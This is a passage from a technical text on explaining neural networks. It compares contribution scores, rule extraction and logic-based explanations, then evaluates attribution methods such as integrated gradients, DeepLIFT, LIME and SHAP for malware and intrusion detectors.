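A more exact calculation doesn't help, because the Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5) in both networks. For i₁, the Shapley value is

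½ [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

This comes to ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 for "either" and ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 for "both". The networks differ in when i₁ matters, but the average is ½ in each case. If the inputs were two suspicious properties of a program, removing one would clear the program under "both" but not under "either". With three binary features, each feature scores ⅓ under "at least one", "at least two" and "all three".

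Running the network on (1, 0) and (0, 1) answers the question here, but with n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to test. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic a network uses. Researchers looking for rules therefore collect scores from many inputs.

### Phrases from text classifiers

Sundararajan and colleagues took a first step toward such rules with a network that predicts the type of answer to a question, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Engineers usually write rules for this task by hand, based on trigger phrases. The researchers trained the network on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, and applied integrated gradients with all-zero word vectors as the reference. Familiar triggers such as "how many" received high scores. The scores also suggested a new rule, that questions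 containing "total number" have numeric answers.

They also exposed a bad rule. In a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, the word "charles" triggered a yes-or-no answer. A name has no bearing on the type of answer, so the network had probably learned a coincidence in its training questions. Finding this helps with debugging, but it also means that someone has to check each phrase before adopting it as a rule. The paper gives only a handful of example questions and doesn't report how often either phrase decides the prediction.

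Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, tested their phrases by building a classifier from them. They used scores designed for LSTMs, not DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. An LSTM updates an internal memory, c, after each word, and they credited each word with the change it made. The factor for word j and class i is

βᵢⱼ = exp(Wᵢ · [o ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))])

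Here Wᵢ holds the output weights for class i, o is a gate that controls how much of the memory reaches the output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The logarithms of the factors add up to the logit, a property similar to completeness with an empty text as the reference. A refined version, cell decomposition, also accounts for how much of each word's contribution the LSTM later forgets.

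To find phrases, they collected runs of consecutive words whose factors exceeded 1.1 for some class. For each phrase, they multiplied its words' factors and averaged the product over every occurrence, separately for each class. If a phrase averages 6 for positive reviews and 2 for negative ones, its ratio is 3 and it counts as a positive phrase. The resulting classifier checks phrases in order from the highest ratio to the lowest and returns the class of the first one it finds in the text.

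They tested it on Yelp reviews, on sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), and on WikiMovies, where the task is to answer questions about films from Wikipedia articles. The LSTMs had between 150 and 512 hidden units. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Classifier | Yelp | Film reviews | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
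| Phrases from the simpler factors β | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The phrase lists also serve as a test of the scores, and gradients did much worse than either LSTM method. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the gradient version added scores where the others multiplied them. Many of the phrases make sense, such as "never go back there" for a bad restaurant, but string matching ignores context. For example, "is a great" also matches a review that praises a film's subject and then complains that Hollywood wasted it. On the film reviews, an older method that only counts words had reached 82.6% accuracy, so the phrases are more useful for describing the LSTM than for replacing it.

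### Recurring patterns in DNA

Geneticists apply the same idea to DeepLIFT scores on a much larger scale. A DNA network often spreads the detection of one motif over many neurons, so the patterns that individual neurons respond to are fragmentary and overlap. TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, looks for patterns in the scores instead, because these combine information from all the neurons. It works in four stages:

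1. Add up the scores inside a short window that slides along each sequence. Keep the windows whose totals are too large to be chance, judged against shuffled sequences or a fitted noise distribution.
2. Take the strongest window in a sequence, extend it on both sides, and discard any windows that overlap it by more than half. Repeat until no windows remain.
3. If the network has several outputs, group the segments by which outputs they raise or lower.
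4. Within each group, compare the segments with one another and cluster similar ones into motifs.

The comparison also uses estimated scores for letters that do not occur at a given position. DeepLIFT has a multiplier for every possible letter at each position, so the program can estimate another letter's score by multiplying that letter's multiplier by its difference from the reference. With a reference of zero and multipliers of 2 for A and −1 for C, an A in the sequence scores 2 and a hypothetical C in its place scores −1. The estimate assumes that the multipliers would stay the same if the letter changed. It shows which other letters could also have supported the network's output at that position, which helps match imperfect copies of a motif.

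*Promoter sequence and architecture determine expression variability* applied DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to a network that classified promoters by how much their genes' activity varies. Promoters are the stretches of DNA that control where genes switch on. TF-MoDISco grouped 18,035 high-scoring segments from low-variability promoters into 41 clusters, and 21,942 from high-variability promoters into 47. *JASPAR 2026*, a reference database of the patterns that regulatory proteins bind to, now includes 353 patterns that its curators found with the same two tools, covering 240 proteins.

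The JASPAR curators required independent laboratory evidence for these patterns, and *ChromBPNet* shows why that matters. One way to find accessible DNA is to cut it with the enzyme DNase-I, which cuts some sequences more readily than others. A network trained on the resulting data learns this bias along with the biology. In one region of the genome, the contribution scores highlighted the bias until the researchers corrected for it, and then the motifs of two regulatory proteins stood out. The network really uses the enzyme's bias, as with "charles", so better scores would not have removed it.

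A motif also gives only the condition of an if-then rule, and the prediction may depend on how many copies of the motif the sequence contains and which other motifs are nearby.

### Extracting rules directly

Other methods extract complete rule sets without using contribution scores. Pedagogical methods label many inputs with the network's predictions and fit a decision tree or a rule set to those labels. TREPAN, a well-known example from 1994, chooses its own inputs to query. Decompositional methods build rules from the activations of the network's hidden units.

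Both kinds need two measures of quality. Accuracy is how often the rules give the right answer, and fidelity is how often they match the network's answer. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If a network and a rule set are each right 80% of the time but are wrong on different inputs, they disagree on 40% of inputs.

Fidelity can also mislead when one class is rare. If a detector flags 1% of files, a rule set that labels every file harmless matches it 99% of the time. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, address this with a decision tree that penalizes errors differently depending on the class. In tests of two neural network models on eight datasets, their method produced fewer and shorter rules on average than older extractors. They also point out that a plain list of rules does not show which features matter most, which is what contribution scores are designed to show.

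#### Imitating the outputs

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets, mutates and recombines them for 200 generations, and favors those that most often match the network's predictions. An optional second goal favors rule sets with fewer conditions. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and classified patients in three medical datasets.

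The researchers trained each network on typical patients, those in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and kept the patients with extreme values for testing. On typical patients, the rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network. For diabetes with the 80% split, the rules were 72.0% accurate and the network 74.9%. Adding the goal of using fewer conditions cut the average rule set in that case from about 103 conditions to 6, and accuracy rose slightly to 72.4%.

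On patients with extreme values, the rules were often more accurate than the network. For breast cancer with the 80% split, their accuracy was 90.9% and the network's was 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a sign that the rules capture general principles. But the gap also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 15% of those patients, so they are a poor explanation of what the network does, though they may be the better classifier there.

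NeuroRule can also work without the original data, by querying the network on random inputs. For heart disease with the 80% split, this lowered accuracy on typical patients from 90.0% to 83.5%. Random inputs often fall where the network had no training data, so NeuroRule fits its rules partly to unreliable predictions.

#### Reading the hidden units

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) work backward from the output. They use C5.0, a standard decision-tree program, to find conditions on the last hidden layer that predict the network's training labels. They then predict each of these conditions from the layer below, and repeat this until the conditions refer to the input features. This produces a logic program whose rules follow the layers of the network.

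Their small example is a network with two binary inputs that should output 1 only if the inputs differ, a function known as XOR. Its hidden layers have four units and two units. The extracted rules form a chain:

- The output is 0 if the first unit in the upper layer is at most −0.372.
- That unit is at most −0.372 if the second unit in the lower layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The lower unit is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

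Putting these together gives the correct rule, that the output is 0 if the inputs are equal.

The main test used 1,000 examples with ten numerical features, where the label was the XOR of the first two features after rounding. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units was 96.3% accurate, and the rules were 94% accurate. Trieu and Son compare the 94% with 91.8% for ECLAIRE, an earlier decompositional method, but that figure came from a different network with three hidden layers. When they ran ECLAIRE on their own networks, it did worse than their method overall and varied more. On one network, its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5%, depending on the part of the data used for testing.

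On a harder version of the task, in which the label depends on three features, the rules were 83.4% accurate and the network 91.9%. A decision tree built directly from the data with an algorithm related to C5.0 reached only 52.3%, so the network's hidden units clearly helped. However, Trieu and Son measure fidelity as the ratio between the rules' and the network's accuracy, which doesn't show how often the two agree. Their logic programs also grow in proportion to the network and can become too long to read.

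Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, handled a far larger network, a version of the language model DistilBERT with six layers and about 66 million parameters. It sorts Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each class, their method looks for hidden units that respond to that class more than to the others. It measures this by the purity of a threshold t:

purity(t) = share of the class's posts with activation ≥ t + share of other posts with activation < t

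If a unit reaches the threshold on 90% of sad posts and stays below it on 80% of the others, its purity is 1.7 out of a possible 2. The researchers kept the 15 purest units for each class, recorded which of them were active together, and used a decision tree to shorten the resulting rules. Rules built from last-layer units were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the full model, but rules built from first-layer units were only 38.92% accurate.

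That match explains less than it seems to, because the conditions refer to units in the last layer, so the model must do nearly all its computation before anyone can apply the rules. To translate the rules into words, Geng and colleagues masked one keyword at a time and checked whether a rule stopped applying. The words for sadness included "sad", "lost" and "nightmare". Used on their own, the words reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. Masking one word at a time can miss words that are redundant with each other, just as removing one input from the saturated network changes nothing.

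The same researchers compared their method with earlier ones on small benchmarks. On the XOR data, their rules were 89.6% accurate, compared with 91.8% for ECLAIRE and 96.7% for a newer method, CGXPLAIN. The 94% from xDNN(ASP) is therefore not the highest published figure. On simulated telescope signals, their method and ECLAIRE were both 84.6% accurate, but their method took 17 seconds and produced 6 rules, while ECLAIRE took 240 seconds and produced 392.

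The table gives one result for each of these studies, and the tasks differ too much to rank the methods.

| Study | Network | Conditions refer to | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and Szlam | LSTM with 512 hidden units | Phrases | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| Kodavanti and colleagues | Hidden layers of 32 and 16 units | Patient data | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Trieu and Son | One hidden layer of 128 units | Hidden units, then input features | 96.3% | 94.0% |
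| Geng and colleagues | DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Hidden units | 80.59% | 80.58% |

### Explanations with a guarantee

Extracted rules only approximate the network. Logic-based explanations are exact, but each covers a single prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee, though another explanation of the same prediction may contain fewer features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, read such an explanation directly as an if-then rule.

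If-then rules can distinguish the two networks that contribution scores could not. At (1, 1), the saturated network has two abductive explanations, i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 1, each sufficient alone. The minimum network has only one, which contains both inputs. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if allowed to vary. That set contains both inputs in the saturated network, but either input alone is enough in the minimum network.

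Finding one abductive explanation takes one check per feature. Huang and Marques-Silva's main example is a function that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. Start with all three features fixed and try to free each in turn:

1. Free x₃. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the output is always 0, so x₃ can stay free.
2. Free x₁ as well. The input (0, 0, 1) gives 1, so x₁ must stay fixed.
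3. Free x₂ instead. The input (1, 1, 1) gives 1, so x₂ must stay fixed.

The only abductive explanation for this input is "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 0". Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise, so x₃ is irrelevant here.

### The case against Shapley scores

The Shapley value of x₃ is nevertheless ⅛. Huang and Marques-Silva use the version of the Shapley value that treats every possible input as equally likely, which amounts to averaging the scores over all eight possible references. The table also gives the scores against two single references:

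| Feature | Relevant? | Average over all references | Reference (0, 0, 0) | Reference (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | Yes | −¼ | −½ | 0 |
| x₂ = 0 | Yes | −⅜ | 0 | −1 |
| x₃ = 1 | No | ⅛ | ½ | 0 |

The score of ⅛ for x₃ is the average of its scores against all eight references, which are ½ for the two where x₁ and x₃ are both 0, and 0 for the other six. When x₁ is 0, x₃ determines the output, so switching x₃ to 1 before x₁ raises the output. With (0, 0, 0) as the only reference, the irrelevant x₃ scores higher than the relevant x₂, which scores 0 because it matches the reference.

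The opposite error occurs at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. x₁ is relevant there because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together guarantee the output. But its average Shapley value is 0, because learning x₁ raises the expected output when only x₂ is already known and lowers it by the same amount when only x₃ is known.

Huang and Marques-Silva searched through logical functions of three and four variables and found that such problems, including irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones, are not uncommon. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) presents a case in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), one cause is that Shapley values count every combination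 of features, including some that should play no part in an explanation.

The result does not depend on the exact meaning of "minimal". *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points out that if explanations had to contain the fewest possible features, every feature irrelevant under the original definition would still be irrelevant. It also reports first experiments on publicly available classifiers in which Shapley values gave misleading rankings.

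The examples above concern exact Shapley values, but software that approximates these values can introduce further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP library's scores with exact Shapley values for 3,200 decision-tree predictions. SHAP ordered every pair of features correctly for only 113 predictions (3.5%).

### The reply

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that attribution methods may aim to rank features by importance, not to select the ones that guarantee a prediction. A defender of Shapley values can go further and say that ⅛ is the correct value for what the method measures. Averaged over the references, x₃ raised the output, and x₁ and x₂ lowered it by more. The dummy axiom doesn't require a zero for x₃ either, because x₃ determines the output whenever x₁ is 0.

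The critics reply that people use the scores to decide where to look. They quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, according to which any feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a score of zero. The critics take this to mean the prediction at (1, 0, 1), where changing x₃ has no effect as long as x₁ keeps its value. A defender would also count any effect x₃ has as the inputs change from the reference to that point. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about what users take a score to mean.

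The malware detector from the discussion of references shows how both answers can be useful. It adds 3 to its logit if a program records keystrokes and subtracts 2 if the program has a valid signature. With a harmless signed program as the reference, an unsigned keystroke recorder scored 3 for the keystrokes and 2 for the missing signature. Suppose the detector raises an alert whenever the logit is above 0. Recording keystrokes then guarantees an alert, because even a signed program that does so has a logit of 1. The missing signature doesn't affect the alert, although it accounts for two fifths of the total score.

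If the threshold were 2, a signature would prevent the alert and both properties would be relevant, but the scores would not change. An analyst needs the scores to understand why the logit is 3 instead of −2, and the logic-based explanation to find out whether a signature would have prevented the alert.

Logic-based explanations have drawbacks of their own. The guarantee has to cover every combination of feature values, including ones that no real program could have, so a single impossible exception can add conditions to the rule. Relevance is also all-or-nothing, so a feature that matters in one combination out of a million is as relevant as one that matters in half of them.

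Huang and Marques-Silva suggest an alternative score that counts how often a feature appears in abductive explanations and gives more weight to short ones. Irrelevant features then always score zero. But the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the score is practical only for fairly simple models.

They also argue that any fix for Shapley values is unlikely to be fast to compute. For one class of logical circuits, known algorithms compute exact Shapley values quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. A corrected score that was zero only for irrelevant features would show whether a feature is relevant, so a fast way to compute it for these circuits would give a fast solution to every NP-complete problem.

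### What each form can answer

| Form | Question | Computation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution scores | How far did each feature move this output from the reference output? | From two forward passes and one backward pass for DeepLIFT | Cannot separate "either" from "both" |
| Patterns found from scores | What does the network repeatedly respond to? | Scores for many inputs, then a search or clustering | Gives conditions without a guaranteed prediction |
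| Extracted rule set | What does the network predict in general? | Many runs of the network, then a search for rules | Disagrees with the network on some inputs |
| Abductive explanation | Which feature values guarantee this prediction? | One proof per feature | Hard for large networks, and gives no sizes |
| Contrastive explanation | Which features could change this prediction? | One proof per feature | Hard for large networks, and may rely on unrealistic changes |

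The proofs are the main obstacle for neural networks. Each proof must show that no setting of the free features changes the prediction, and 20 free binary features have about a million settings. Smaller inputs make the approach more practical, and researchers have compared logic-based and Shapley explanations for security in 5G networks.

An analyst can often get part of the answer without a proof. If three properties of a file have high scores, the analyst can run the detector on all eight combinations of those properties while keeping the file's other features fixed. The results show whether the alert depends on one of the three, on two together or on all of them. A rule found this way is known to hold only for that file, so the analyst has to test it on other files before using it to filter alerts.

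## Selecting an explanation method for a security classifier

Most tests of attribution methods use photographs, where people can see thousands of pixel scores at a glance. But a malware detector may read thousands of permissions, function calls or bytes, whose scores an analyst has to read as a list. Analysts are also short of time. *SoK*, a review of explanation methods for security (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), cites a survey in which analysts hesitated to use explanations, partly because they make investigations take longer. Attackers also choose the inputs, so a method that fails on unusual files may fail on the ones that matter most.

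*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines six criteria for these conditions and uses them to compare six methods on four detectors. The study appeared at a security conference in 2020, and later researchers have reused its criteria.

### The methods and the detectors

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and ε-LRP need access to the network's weights. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query the network, so they also work on a detector whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

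LIME makes copies of the input with random features set to zero, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each feature's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The study uses KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that does the same but weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, introduced a method of that name for security data. It replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture of K of them:

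f(x) = π₁(β₁ · x + ε₁) + … + π_K(β_K · x + ε_K)

βⱼ holds the coefficients of model j, πⱼ is its weight and εⱼ is random error. A mixture can follow a curved decision boundary more closely than one linear model. LEMNA also pushes neighboring features toward similar scores, which suits sequences such as program code. Guo and colleagues tested it on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions start in compiled programs. They reported that its explanations matched the networks far better than those of earlier methods.

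Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors:

- Drebin+ flags Android malware from properties such as requested permissions, function calls and network addresses. It has two hidden layers of 200 units.
- Mimicus+ flags malicious PDF files from 135 yes-or-no features of the document's structure.
- DAMD is a convolutional network that reads the raw instructions of an Android app, which can number more than half a million.
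- VulDeePecker is an LSTM that looks for security flaws in C and C++ code, 50 tokens at a time.

Their accuracy ranged from 90.8% for VulDeePecker to 99.4% for Mimicus+.

### Descriptive accuracy and sparsity

Descriptive accuracy is a deletion test. For each k, the researchers calculated

DA_k = score of the original class with the k highest-scored features set to 0

For DAMD, they replaced instructions with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced tokens with a vector of zeros. The prediction should fall quickly if the removed features mattered to it, so a smaller area under the curve is better:

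| Detector | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated gradients did best on three detectors and nearly tied with LIME on the fourth. On DAMD, only integrated gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal made much difference. LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four detectors, including Mimicus+, which Warnecke and colleagues modeled on the PDF classifier from the LEMNA paper.

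The gradient and LRP perform almost equally well on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, probably because both detectors use binary features. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP equals gradient times input. For a feature with a value of 1, that is just the gradient, so the two methods rank the features that are present in the same order. Results on these two detectors therefore give an analyst little basis for choosing between the methods.

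Sparsity measures whether a method singles out a few features. The researchers scaled the feature scores to lie between −1 and 1 and calculated the share within a distance r of zero. If eight of ten scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the share at r = 0.1 is 0.8. They then plotted this share as r grows from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve, so higher values mean sparser explanations. For one GoldDream malware sample, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048. Sparsity is of little use without accuracy, since a method could highlight a few features that don't matter.

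### Stability and efficiency

A method is stable if it picks the same top features each time it explains the same input. The researchers ran each method three times and measured the overlap between the top ten features, or the top 50 for DAMD. Efficiency means that explanations arrive without holding up the analyst's work, and the study sets no fixed limit. The averages over the four detectors were:

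| Method | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| SHAP | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.05 seconds for LRP, which is the sum of its four times and not their average.)

The methods that use the weights involve no random sampling, so they give the same scores on every run. They can still be inaccurate, as the gradient's poor results on DAMD show. The query-based methods were least stable on DAMD, where the overlap was 0.04 or less. But LIME and LEMNA fitted their models to only 500 altered copies of each input, which is very few for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions. Using more copies would have made the scores more stable but the methods slower.

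LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app, which had 530,000 features. LIME's times, which look competitive with those of integrated gradients, exclude the time spent creating the altered copies and running the detector on them.

### Inputs without a usable explanation

Warnecke and colleagues also require a usable explanation for every input and call this requirement completeness. It is unrelated to the other use of the term, which means that scores add up to the output difference. For example, the plain gradient meets their requirement, although its scores don't add up to that difference.

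LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can locate the decision boundary only if some of the altered copies of an input change class. The researchers found that 5% of the copies can be enough. On Drebin+, 97.1% of the malicious apps reached 5%, but only 24.2% of the benign ones did. Averaged over the four detectors, about a third of inputs fell below this threshold. Random deletions often remove the few features that make an app look malicious, but deleting features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious.

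An analyst explaining an alert would therefore seldom get an empty explanation. Empty explanations are more likely after a missed attack, when the analyst wants to know why the detector classified a file as harmless.

The study counts the gradient, integrated gradients and LRP as complete by construction, which is too generous. Saturation can make every gradient zero, and integrated gradients returns only zeros when the reference is all zeros and the file has none of the listed features.

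### Robustness

The last criterion, robustness, is whether a method resists deliberate manipulation. An attacker can change an explanation without changing the prediction, and Warnecke and colleagues concluded from earlier research, rather than their own experiments, that none of the six methods is safe from this. An explanation that looks harmless is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an alert.

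### Artefacts in the data

The researchers also read the explanations as an analyst would, and report that all four detectors relied partly on features unrelated to security.

The number of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious files in Mimicus+. This makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript, but the dataset exaggerates the pattern. JavaScript appeared in 88% of its malicious files and only about 6% of its benign ones. The detector also used the number of boxes in US letter size, which has no obvious connection with malware.

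Drebin+ classified several apps as benign because they used a touchscreen, appeared in the phone's launcher and had permission to use the internet, but these features are common in malware too. It flagged malware based on better evidence, including permission to send text messages, which fits a family of malware that earns money by secretly texting premium numbers.

VulDeePecker gave high scores to semicolons, brackets and equality signs, a sign of overfitting. Its preprocessing also cuts off code after 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. In one example, both integrated gradients and LIME highlighted placeholders that stood for buffer sizes of 50 and 100. A programmer who looks at the original code sees that the second doesn't fit into the first. The highlighting made the detector look as if it had recognized this flaw, but the network never received the numbers.

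The paper's examples for DAMD are all encouraging. In every GoldDream sample, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted the same sequence of instructions, which belongs to the code that intercepts text messages and calls. The paper mentions artefacts in all four systems in its general conclusion, but describes none for DAMD.

The best-ranked method did not have to be perfect to produce these findings. A feature that repeatedly ranks near the top but makes no sense is worth investigating, and analysts can then check it directly in the data, as with the JavaScript counts.

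### DeepLIFT and the use of zeros

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for security. They left out DeepLIFT because of its close relationship to integrated gradients, citing Ancona and colleagues. But the two methods gave different results on the LSTM that Ancona and colleagues tested, so this argument is weakest for VulDeePecker, which is also an LSTM. The argument also applies only to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. The RevealCancel rule could give different results on a detector that reacts to combinations of properties.

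The deletion test may also have favored methods that use zero as their reference, because it deleted features by setting them to zero. This can't easily explain why LIME and SHAP lost, since the study describes both as setting features to zero too. But the result is weaker evidence for someone who uses a harmless file as the reference. The test also couldn't check the scores of features that a file lacked.

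### Later comparisons

Bhusal and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and seven other methods on three tasks, which were finding anomalies in system logs, detecting PDF malware and detecting manipulated images. They measured, among other things, the correlation between the scores and the drop in the predicted probability when the features change. Averaged over the tasks, this correlation was 0.777 for integrated gradients, 0.667 for DeepLIFT, 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP. This supports the earlier preference for methods that use the weights, except that the plain gradient came last at 0.105. Gradient times input reached 0.668.

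In the PDF malware example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients listed the same ten features in the same order, so either method alone would have been enough. In the system log example, where the network was an LSTM, DeepLIFT scored the first event in a suspicious sequence highest, while integrated gradients scored a different event highest. The researchers used Captum, which has difficulty with PyTorch's built-in LSTM, and this may have caused the disagreement.

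A security expert who looked at the log example preferred the explanation from integrated gradients. The expert on PDF malware would have used only methods that ranked the position of images first, as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did. These judgments reflect how plausible the explanations seemed, though, and an expert can't know from experience what a particular network has learned. In all three tasks, the experts gave the explanations low ratings as a guide to action. They asked for confidence levels and for a description of why a feature mattered.

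Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) ranked the methods differently in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*. They trained an LSTM to separate important from irrelevant alerts at the security center of Tallinn University of Technology, using 10,000 groups of alerts of each kind. DeepLIFT did better than integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME on faithfulness, simplicity, stability under small changes to the input, and agreement with the center's analysts. The analysts had named five features they considered decisive, including how often a detection rule fires per day.

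The researchers calculated the SHAP scores with DeepExplainer, which is a form of DeepLIFT, so any difference between the SHAP and DeepLIFT scores must come from the references or the software. Agreement with analysts again measures plausibility.

A reference can also easily acquire an unintended meaning with this data. A port number of −1 stands for alerts that involve several ports, and the researchers scaled every feature so that its lowest value became 0. A reference of zeros would therefore represent traffic on several ports rather than no traffic.

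Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied the six criteria to neural networks that classify attacks in three network traffic datasets. LRP did best overall, integrated gradients was the fastest, and DeepLIFT led only in completeness. They defined completeness in yet another way, as the share of inputs for which changing the two highest-scored features changes the predicted class.

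The result depended heavily on the data. For DeepLIFT, the share was 98% for port scans in the CICIDS-2017 dataset and 0% for port scans in the RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 dataset. The corresponding shares were 31% and 95% for integrated gradients, and 0% and 100% for LRP. The researchers also measured descriptive accuracy differently, by training new networks without the top features, so those figures don't show which features the original network used.

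We can't infer much from Arreche and Abdallah's timings about whether DeepLIFT is practical with a single reference. On CICIDS-2017, DeepLIFT took 1,324 seconds for 10,000 inputs, while integrated gradients took 0.4 seconds. However, their DeepLIFT runs also used DeepExplainer. Going from 2,500 to 10,000 inputs made DeepLIFT 14 times slower, which suggests that the set of references may have grown too.

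*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison and covers five security tasks, but it does not include DeepLIFT. It confirms that the query-based methods are unstable and slow. On PDF malware, two runs of the same method shared on average 12% of their top ten features with LIME and 38% with LEMNA. Explaining the whole PDF test set took 11 seconds with integrated gradients, 194 seconds with LIME and 38 minutes with LEMNA.

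Two other findings differ from the earlier study. LEMNA was sparser than integrated gradients on all three tasks it could handle, for example scoring 0.970 to 0.904 on PDF malware. Occlusion did best when the researchers replaced the top features with random values instead of zeros. The low stability of LIME and SHAP is a more dependable result, and it also appears outside security. *Beyond single-model XAI*, a 2025 study of explanations from several models, gives DeepLIFT a robustness score of 85 on a standard census dataset, compared with 18 for LIME and 14 for SHAP.

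Practitioners have been slow to change methods. *eDySec* (2026), which detects malicious packages in the main public repository of Python software, still relies mainly on SHAP and LIME because they work with any model. It uses DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as supplements.

### Features that carry the same information

Security features often overlap because software extracts them from the same file. For instance, compressing a program to disguise it changes its byte counts, its readable text and its entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look). *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) analyzes how this overlap affects Shapley values, which depend on how the method fills in features it has not yet included.

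Interventional SHAP fills them in from other files, whatever the known features are. It may then combine the header of one program with the text of another and ask the detector about a file that couldn't exist. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known features, but it can give credit to features that the detector ignores. If m features carry exactly the same information and the detector reads only one of them, each receives

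φ = (output − average output) / m

Suppose high entropy raises a detector's output by 4 above its average. If the table also contains one redundant feature that the detector never uses, entropy and that feature each score 2. With three such features, all four score 1. If an unused feature partly overlaps with entropy, the sign of its score depends on the files in the dataset, so changing the files can switch it from positive to negative.

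Mohseni and colleagues tested this effect in detectors made of decision trees by adding exact copies of features. In one test with 20 copied features, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution, close to the predicted half, while the detector's accuracy stayed the same. Mohseni and colleagues blame the explanation method, but by their own account the trees could use either the originals or the copies, and any copies the trees used should receive attribution. Either way, adding up the scores of closely related features gives more stable results than ranking them individually. In the entropy example, the total is 4 however many redundant features the table contains.

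### Choosing for a particular detector

An analyst with access to the weights of a dense or convolutional detector can start with either DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The identical lists for PDF malware suggest that the choice of reference will often matter more than the choice between the two methods. For an LSTM, integrated gradients is safer unless the DeepLIFT software has a proper rule for products.

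Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME when the classifier's weights are unavailable. Because LIME is unstable, it makes sense to run it several times and keep only the features that recur. The researchers also trained a substitute network on the detector's predictions and explained the substitute with LRP. The top ten features for the substitute overlapped with those for the original by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. This was more overlap than the query-based methods achieved, but three to five of the ten features still differed.

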